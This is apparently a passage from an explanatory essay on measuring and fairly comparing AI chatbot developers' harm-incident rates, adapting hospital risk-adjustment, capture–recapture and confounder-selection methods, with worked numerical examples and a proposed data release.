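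The most direct fix is to run one detector over random samples of every developer's conversations, including those the developer didn't flag. This removes differences in how sensitive the developers' own detectors are. The shared detector may still be more accurate for some products than others, since a detector trained on one chatbot's style may miss subtler harm from another, so people need to check a sample of its results for each product.

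Reading unflagged conversations at random would be very slow. In the opening example, A's detector missed 80 harmful conversations among 992,000, or one in 12,400. To find 20 of them, auditors would have to read about 248,000 conversations. At B, where the detector missed only 20, they would have to read every unflagged conversation to find that many.

A second detector that works differently can reduce this work. Suppose an auditor's detector finds 200 harmful conversations at A, and 160 of them are among the 320 that A's own detector found. The auditor's detector caught half of A's known cases, so if it also catches half of the cases A's detector missed, the total is 320 × 200 ÷ 160 = 400. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. The estimate is too low if both detectors tend to miss the same cases, which is likely when harm is subtle. If the detectors had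 190 cases in common instead of 160, for example, the estimate would be only 337.

Auditors could also plant scripted harmful conversations and count how many each company's detector catches. If A's detector catches 80% of them, its 320 confirmed cases imply about 400 in total. But scripts may be easier to recognise than real conversations, and a company that learned about the test could tune its detector to pass.

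Someone also has to judge which conversations were harmful. Research on English hospitals offers a model. For *Avoidability of hospital deaths and association with hospital-wide mortality ratios* (Hogan, Zipfel and colleagues, 2015), trained doctors read the case records of patients who had died at 34 hospital trusts and judged whether each death was probably avoidable. The researchers chose the trusts at random from across the range of mortality ratios to test whether a high ratio went with more avoidable deaths. An AI audit should likewise include developers with good published records, since a developer may have a good record only because it found few of its incidents.

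The case-mix data need an independent source as well. *A population health approach to reducing observational intensity bias* (Wennberg, Sharp and colleagues, 2014), a follow-up to the Medicare study, tested two ways of adjusting for risk that don't depend on how closely doctors observe their patients. For chatbots, researchers could ask new users of every product the same questions about their health and circumstances instead of relying on each developer's labels. The survey could have selection bias, because people who refuse to answer may differ from those who agree, but the developer would have less control over that bias.

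Even with complete access to the logs, auditors would miss some harm. A person who follows dangerous advice may never mention the result to the chatbot, and someone who is badly hurt may stop using it. To count those cases, auditors would have to follow a sample of users outside the product, with their consent, or link their accounts to medical or police records.

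## How can an analyst sort the factors and adjust only for case mix?

Even with complete incident counts, an analyst must decide which differences between developers to adjust for. It is safer to decide before seeing any incident rates, because afterwards it is tempting to pick the adjustment that gives the expected answer.

The analyst should first write down which product versions to compare, over what period and for what kind of incident, and who will use the result. The procedure below is for a parent or regulator who needs the total effect of whole products, not a comparison of models.

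The analyst should next draw a causal diagram that includes every factor anyone has proposed adjusting for, as well as important factors nobody has measured. At this stage, CMS tells designers of hospital measures to consult published research, clinicians, patient advocates and hospitals. The analyst should also consult AI developers, because their engineers know which features change users' behaviour, but developers have an interest in describing their own effects as case mix.

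The analyst then asks three questions about each factor:

1. Was it fixed before the user met the product?
2. Could the developer have changed it?
3. Is it a consequence of the product, of an incident, or of both?

A factor that affects the risk of an incident is normally case mix if the answers are yes, no and no.

### Why timing and control are separate tests

The first two questions can have different answers, as these examples show.

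| | The developer couldn't change it | The developer could change it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed before first use | The user's age | Whether the user saw the company's advertising |
| Arose after first use | A death in the user's family | The length of the user's conversations |

If a company advertises to lonely people, the analyst should adjust for their loneliness, which they bring with them, and not for whether they saw the advertisement. An advertisement that affects only which product people choose is an instrumental variable, like the brand of phone in the earlier example. An analyst who looked only at timing might adjust for the advertisement too.

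A rule that allowed adjustment only for what happened before sign-up would also exclude a death in the family a month later, although the developer didn't cause it. If product A has older users than product B, more of them will lose a partner while using it. Adjusting for age removes much of this difference. An analyst who also wants to adjust for the deaths should get them from public records, because users will mention more deaths to a chatbot that asks more personal questions.

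The control test has a different weakness, because a developer can change almost anything about its user base. Its choice of which languages to support affects how many Hindi speakers use its chatbot, but doesn't change anyone's language. So the analyst should ask whether the developer could change the factor for a given person, not how common it is among users. Language is case mix by that standard. A user's mood is case mix only until the first conversation, since the chatbot's replies can change it after that.

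### Factors that pass both tests and still cause bias

Suppose half of all chatbot users are technology enthusiasts, who use product A, and the other half use product B. In each half, 20% of people are depressed. The products are equally safe, with 10 incidents per 10,000 depressed users and 1 per 10,000 others, so both have an overall rate of 2.8 per 10,000 users.

Suppose also that an online forum attracts everyone who is depressed or enthusiastic about technology. People joined it before they used either product, and neither developer influenced the forum. But an analyst who compares only forum members will find a rate of 2.8 for A and 10 for B, because every B user in the forum is depressed. Membership is a collider, since both depression and enthusiasm lead people to join.

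*A Crash Course in Good and Bad Controls* (Cinelli, Forney and Pearl, 2020) includes this structure, called M-bias, among 17 causal diagrams that show when adjusting for a factor helps, harms or makes no difference. The diagrams also include the opposite case, a factor that arises after treatment but is still worth adjusting for.

This can happen when the analyst has data only from survey respondents. Suppose a tenth of each product's users are in trouble. A invites half of its users to take the survey, while B invites a tenth. Half of the invited users respond, whether or not they are in trouble. Among uninvited users, a tenth of those in trouble find the survey and respond, and none of the others do.

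People in trouble then make up 12% of A's respondents and 24% of B's, although the two user bases are identical. Among invited respondents, the share is 10% for both. Adjusting for the invitation therefore removes the bias, even though the developer chose whom to invite and did so after those people had become users.

### Rules for use without a complete diagram

Few analysts will know how every factor in a diagram affects every other. VanderWeele (2019), in *Principles of confounder selection*, compares rules that require less knowledge. One is to adjust for everything measured before treatment, which fails in the forum example. Another is to adjust only for factors that affect both the treatment and the outcome, which can leave out a factor that would be useful to adjust for.

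Suppose losing a job leads people to choose a free chatbot and to drink more, and raises the risk of an incident only through the drinking. If nobody recorded the job losses, the analyst can still remove the bias they cause by adjusting for how much people drank before they first used the chatbot, even though drinking doesn't affect which chatbot people choose.

VanderWeele recommends adjusting for every earlier factor that affects the choice of treatment, the outcome or both, except known instrumental variables. He also recommends adding stand-ins for unmeasured common causes, such as postcode for income. In the forum example, this rule correctly leaves out membership, which affects neither the choice of product nor the risk. If forum members also recommended chatbots to each other, the rule would include membership, and the analyst would need data on depression or enthusiasm to remove all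 the bias.

The rule is attractive because it requires only two judgements about each factor. VanderWeele also cites a proof that if some set of the measured factors is enough to remove confounding, the set of all measured factors that affect the treatment or the outcome is enough too. But there may be no such set. *Methods in causal inference. Part 1* calls the rule an excellent strategy but warns that some confounding will probably remain in most studies without random assignment.

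Statistical software can shorten a long list of possible confounders once the analyst has removed the mediators. But VanderWeele warns that the usual confidence intervals are invalid if the analyst uses the same data to choose the factors and estimate the effect. Using half the data for each task avoids this problem but makes the estimate much less precise.

### The procedure applied to AI products

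The table applies the procedure to a comparison of whole products. "Don't adjust" means the analyst leaves the difference between developers in the comparison.

| Factor | Role | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Age and health at first sign-up | Confounder | Adjust |
| Intent to break the rules before first use | Confounder | Adjust |
| Number of jailbreak attempts | Mediator that also reflects case mix | Don't adjust; use earlier intent |
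| Conversation length | Mediator that also reflects case mix | Don't adjust; use condition at sign-up |
| Filters, memory and tools | Mediator | Don't adjust |
| Free or paid version | Mediator that also reflects case mix | Don't adjust; use age and income |
| Brand of phone with a chatbot installed | Instrumental variable | Don't adjust |
| Flag from the developer's own detector | Collider | Don't adjust or select by it |
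| Distress first recorded after months of use | Confounder and mediator | Report a range |

### When a factor is both a confounder and a mediator

VanderWeele illustrates the problem in the last row with exercise, weight and heart disease. Exercise can reduce weight, which makes weight a mediator. But being heavy can also make exercise harder, which makes weight a confounder. If a study measures exercise and weight at the same time, the analyst can't separate these roles. VanderWeele solves this by adjusting for weight measured in an earlier round of the study, such as a year before the exercise.

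For chatbots, the analyst could follow new users and adjust for their distress at sign-up. These users can stay in the study for years, so this approach doesn't exclude harm that builds up slowly. But if distress was only measured months after sign-up, the analyst has to choose between two biased estimates.

In *To adjust or not to adjust?*, Groenwold, Palmer and Tilling (2021) worked out how large the two biases are when effects are linear. In their model, an unmeasured confounder affects the exposure, the mediator and the outcome. Adjusting for the mediator removes some of the confounding, because the mediator carries information about the confounder. It also removes part of the effect and can add collider bias.

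In their numerical example, the true total effect is 0.28, all of it through the mediator. The estimate is 0.42 without adjustment and 0.03 with it, so the unadjusted estimate is closer, though still wrong.

The answer can be different in other cases. Groenwold and colleagues tried 78,125 combinations of effect strengths and found that neither choice was always better. Adjustment did worse when more of the effect ran through the mediator, and could do better when the confounder was strong. They also applied their formulas to three studies:

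| Exposure and outcome | Factor measured late | Less biased choice |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroticism and death | Self-rated health | Adjusting |
| Blood sugar and blood pressure | Body mass index | Adjusting, in 82.7% of scenarios |
| Early and later reading skill | Skill with the sounds of words | Not adjusting |

The first two results depend on effect strengths that the researchers assumed. The third uses real data from 132 children, for whom the researchers also had the earlier measurement of the confounder. Adjusting for the earlier measurement gave an estimate of 0.70, compared with 0.74 without it and 0.63 with the later measurement. These differences are small compared with each estimate's uncertainty of about 0.26 in either direction.

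Groenwold and colleagues suggest researchers could present both estimates and discuss how biased each might be. If both biases could be too large, they would prefer that researchers collect better data or stop the study.

### How to report a range

As with jailbreak attempts, the true effect doesn't have to lie between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates. Suppose A and B are equally safe, but 10% of A's conversations and 2% of B's involve people who arrived in crisis. With the rates used earlier, A has 0.72 more incidents than B per 10,000 conversations before adjustment. If the analyst adjusts using a classifier that catches only half the crises, the difference is still 0.37, so both estimates are above the true effect of zero.

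The analyst can get a better range by varying the unknown quantity directly. Suppose A had 190 incidents in a million conversations and 10% of those conversations involved a crisis, but the analyst doesn't know how many of the users were already in crisis when they arrived. The analyst uses B's rates as the reference, which are 1 incident per 10,000 conversations for ordinary users and 10 per 10,000 for users in crisis.

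| Share of A's conversations with users who arrived in crisis | Expected incidents | Observed-to-expected ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 118 | 1.61 |
| 4% | 136 | 1.40 |
| 7% | 163 | 1.17 |
| 10% | 190 | 1.00 |
| 15% | 235 | 0.81 |

In the last row, A's product has helped some users out of a crisis, so a larger share arrived in crisis than was recorded later. An analyst who assumed that 10% was the maximum would leave this possibility out of the range.

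If a survey of new users suggested that the share was between 4% and 7%, the analyst could report a ratio of 1.17 to 1.40. With 190 incidents, allowing for chance at the usual 95% level widens that range to about 1.00 to 1.60, even if B's rates are known exactly. The analyst should publish the assumed shares with the range so that anyone with better evidence can recalculate it.

### How adjusting for a true confounder can go too far

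The method of adjustment can also cause an error, even when the factor is a genuine confounder measured accurately at the right time. Suppose A is twice as dangerous as B for every kind of user and attracts many more people who are already in crisis.

| | Developer A | Developer B | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with ordinary users | 200,000 | 800,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Conversations with users in crisis | 800,000 | 200,000 | 1,000,000 |
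| Incidents among ordinary users | 40 | 80 | 120 |
| Incidents among users in crisis | 480 | 60 | 540 |
| Rate per 10,000, ordinary users | 2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Rate per 10,000, users in crisis | 6 | 3 | 5.4 |

A's crude rate is 3.7 times B's. An analyst might adjust for this by pooling the data and using the rates in the last column to predict each developer's incidents. This gives 456 expected incidents for A and 204 for B. A actually had 520 and B had 140, so their observed-to-expected ratios are 1.14 and 0.69, which makes A look 1.66 times as dangerous as B. That is closer than 3.7 to the correct figure of 2, but the adjustment has removed too much of the difference.

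A crisis triples the risk at each developer, but in the pooled data it appears to multiply the risk by 4.5. Most of the crisis conversations took place at A, the more dangerous developer, so the pooled figure includes some of the harm that A itself causes. Adjusting with that figure therefore makes A look safer than it is.

To avoid this, the analyst can estimate how much a crisis raises the incident rate within each developer, and then predict incidents for a typical developer. If a typical developer has 1.5 incidents per 10,000 ordinary users, it should have three times as many, or 4.5, per 10,000 users in crisis. The expected numbers are then 390 for A and 210 for B. The observed-to-expected ratios are 1.33 and 0.67, so the comparison correctly finds A twice as dangerous as B. The choice of 1.5 doesn't affect this result, because a different rate would change both expected numbers by the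 same factor.

Ash and colleagues proposed a corresponding method for hospitals in 2012. Their model includes hospital attributes when estimating how patients' illnesses affect the risk of death, but then predicts every patient's risk as if all were treated at the same "typical" hospital. They set that hospital's level of risk so that the expected deaths at all hospitals add up to the actual total. In the AI example, the typical rates would be 1.65 and 4.95, and A would still be twice as dangerous as B.

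This error can be hard to notice. With a million conversations per developer, chance alone produces a 95% interval of about 1.6 to 2.5 around the correct ratio of 2, which includes the wrong answer of 1.66. With ten million each, the interval narrows to about 1.9 to 2.1 and excludes 1.66.

### Limits of estimating within developers

The simplest way to estimate effects within providers is to give each provider its own fixed term in the regression. Ash and colleagues describe unpublished work in which Wolfe and Kalbfleisch found that this method detected unusual hospitals much better than CMS's kind of model, which treats differences between hospitals as random. CMS's model did worse when sicker patients systematically went to better or worse hospitals.

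But fixed terms make the estimates less precise, and can bias them when a hospital has few deaths. CMS also objects to them because the findings are harder to generalise to other providers. These objections matter less when an analyst compares a few developers with large user bases, though they would still apply to a developer with few incidents.

The method also needs each developer to have both users in crisis and users who aren't. If everyone in crisis used A and everyone else used B, the data couldn't separate the effect of a crisis from the effect of the product. Ash and colleagues warn that even with good adjustment, two hospitals' ratios are comparable only if their patients have nearly the same distribution of risk.

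If a provider is better for some people and worse for others, the analyst should report the groups separately. Estimating a factor's effect within developers doesn't settle whether to adjust for patients' poverty, since every developer may treat the vulnerable group badly.

### Included-variable bias in discrimination research

Researchers who study discrimination call a related problem included-variable bias, a term from the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Ayres used the example of *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, a 1971 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high-school diploma for promotion. The rule excluded many black workers and had little to do with how well people did the job. Adjusting for diplomas in a regression would shrink the racial gap, but it wouldn't show the rule was harmless, because the diploma requirement was how the company excluded those workers.

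Ayres suggested keeping a doubtful factor in the regression but capping its influence at a level the analyst can justify. In the example of A and B, the analyst would let a crisis triple the expected risk but not multiply it by 4.5.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018) developed this idea in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, using 2.2 million police stops of pedestrians in New York City from 2008 to 2011. They asked whether officers frisked black and Hispanic people more often than white people who were equally likely to be carrying a weapon. They estimated each person's chance of carrying a weapon from all the recorded information, then adjusted for that chance alone.

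| Method | Odds of a frisk for black and Hispanic people, relative to white people |
|---|---|
| No adjustment | About 1.7 |
| Adjusting for everything officers recorded before the frisk | About 1.2 |
| Adjusting only for the estimated chance of a weapon | About 2 |

Adjusting for everything hid most of the gap. Officers' records included vague reasons for a stop, such as "furtive movements", which varied with race but predicted weapons poorly. The gap in the last row is larger than the unadjusted one because 2.7% of the white people officers stopped had a weapon, compared with 1.5% of black and 1.7% of Hispanic people.

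Jung and colleagues also tested the methods on simulated stops in which officers ignored race but responded to the other recorded information. The odds of being frisked were still 1.6 to 1.7 times as high for Black and Hispanic people as for white people at the same level of risk. Adjusting for all the recorded information showed almost no gap. This correctly indicated that officers hadn't used race, but it hid the unequal effect of their decisions. A developer can likewise make its product more dangerous without intending to, so evidence that it meant no harm doesn't justify adjusting for its design choices.

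The researchers were less sure whether to adjust for where a stop happened. Police might have a legitimate reason to frisk more people in some neighbourhoods, but adjusting for place could also bring back included-variable bias. The researchers reported results with and without this adjustment. With it, the figure for Hispanic people fell from 1.9 to 1.6, while the figure for black people stayed at about 2.

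They then checked how much an unrecorded factor could change the results. Even if such a factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon, black and Hispanic people would still have been frisked more often at equal risk. To test whether this allowance was large enough, they deleted 20 important variables from the simulated data, and the resulting ranges still contained the true values. A later version of the paper, *Mitigating Included- and Omitted-Variable Bias in Estimates of Disparate Impact*, bases its bounds on a single quantity, the average gap between true and estimated risk.

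An analyst of AI incidents has to adapt the method. A person either has a weapon or doesn't before the officer decides to frisk them, but the risk of a chatbot incident depends partly on the chatbot. The score should therefore use only what was true of users when they arrived, and should predict their risk of an incident with a typical developer's chatbot.

### What random assignment can settle

Assigning people to products at random removes the need to identify confounders. On average, each product then has the same share of lonely, young or hostile users, and the groups are also balanced on traits that nobody thought to measure. The difference in incidents between the groups estimates the product's total effect without any adjustment. Ash and colleagues note that researchers almost never assign patients to hospitals at random. It should be easier to give volunteers free access to one of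 two chatbots, chosen at random.

The main obstacle is that serious incidents are rare. Suppose one product has 9 incidents per 10,000 users and another has 6. A trial would need about 131,000 people per product for an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. If both rates were a hundred times lower, it would need about 13 million people per product.

Researchers could instead give a random group of people a free subscription to one product and let everyone use whatever they liked. Suppose the offer raises the share who use the more dangerous product from 30% to 50%, with everyone else using the safer one. The overall rate would rise from 6.9 to 7.5 incidents per 10,000 people. Dividing the increase of 0.6 by the 20% who switched gives the correct difference of 3 per 10,000. The random offer is an instrumental variable, which researchers use here to estimate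 the effect, not as a factor to adjust for. But because most people don't switch, the study would need about 3.1 million people in each group.

Smaller trials could measure more common outcomes, such as conversation length or signs of distress. They could also test an adjustment method. If the estimate of distress from adjusted logs was close to the trial result for similar users, an analyst would have more reason to trust the same adjustment for rarer harm, though the confounders might differ between the two outcomes.

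Random assignment doesn't make it safe to adjust for what happens afterwards, such as conversation length. To find out whether conversation length itself causes harm, researchers would also have to randomly assign length limits.

What a randomized trial can measure also depends on what researchers assign. If a website sends each visitor to a randomly chosen model behind the same filters, the results describe the models, not the developers' own products. A trial among existing users can't measure the effect of recruiting vulnerable people or turning them away. People in crisis may be unwilling to volunteer, and it would be hard to justify assigning them to a product that researchers suspect is more dangerous. A trial of individual users also can't fully measure harm to others, since one person's fake images may hurt someone in the other group or outside the trial.

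### What developers would have to release

For most serious incidents, analysts will therefore have to rely on ordinary use. The calculation for A and B required only eight numbers, the conversations and incidents for two kinds of user at each developer. None of them identifies anyone. A useful release for a real comparison would contain:

- the number of users, conversations and incidents in each group, with groups defined by users' traits at sign-up
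- how and when the developer recorded those traits, including how many users have no record
- the dates of changes to models, safeguards, default settings and access rules
- the number of people in each group whom the developer rejected or banned
- the results of any random tests, with everyone counted in the group to which the developer first assigned them

Tables like this become impractical with many traits. CMS's models use about 28 patient characteristics, and 28 yes-or-no traits would produce more than 268 million combinations. Many groups would contain one person or nobody, so the table would be statistically useless and could reveal who had been harmed.

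Estimating within developers can avoid this problem, because no company would have to show its users' conversations to a competitor. Each company could run the same program on its own logs and release only the estimated effect of each trait, with its uncertainty. An analyst could combine these estimates into a model of a typical developer and send it back to each company, which would use it to calculate its expected incidents.

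The analyst would still need an independent auditor to check how each company records its users' traits. The adjustment code should also be public. CMS publishes the code for its hospital models, according to Ash and colleagues, so outsiders can see which factors it adjusts for.
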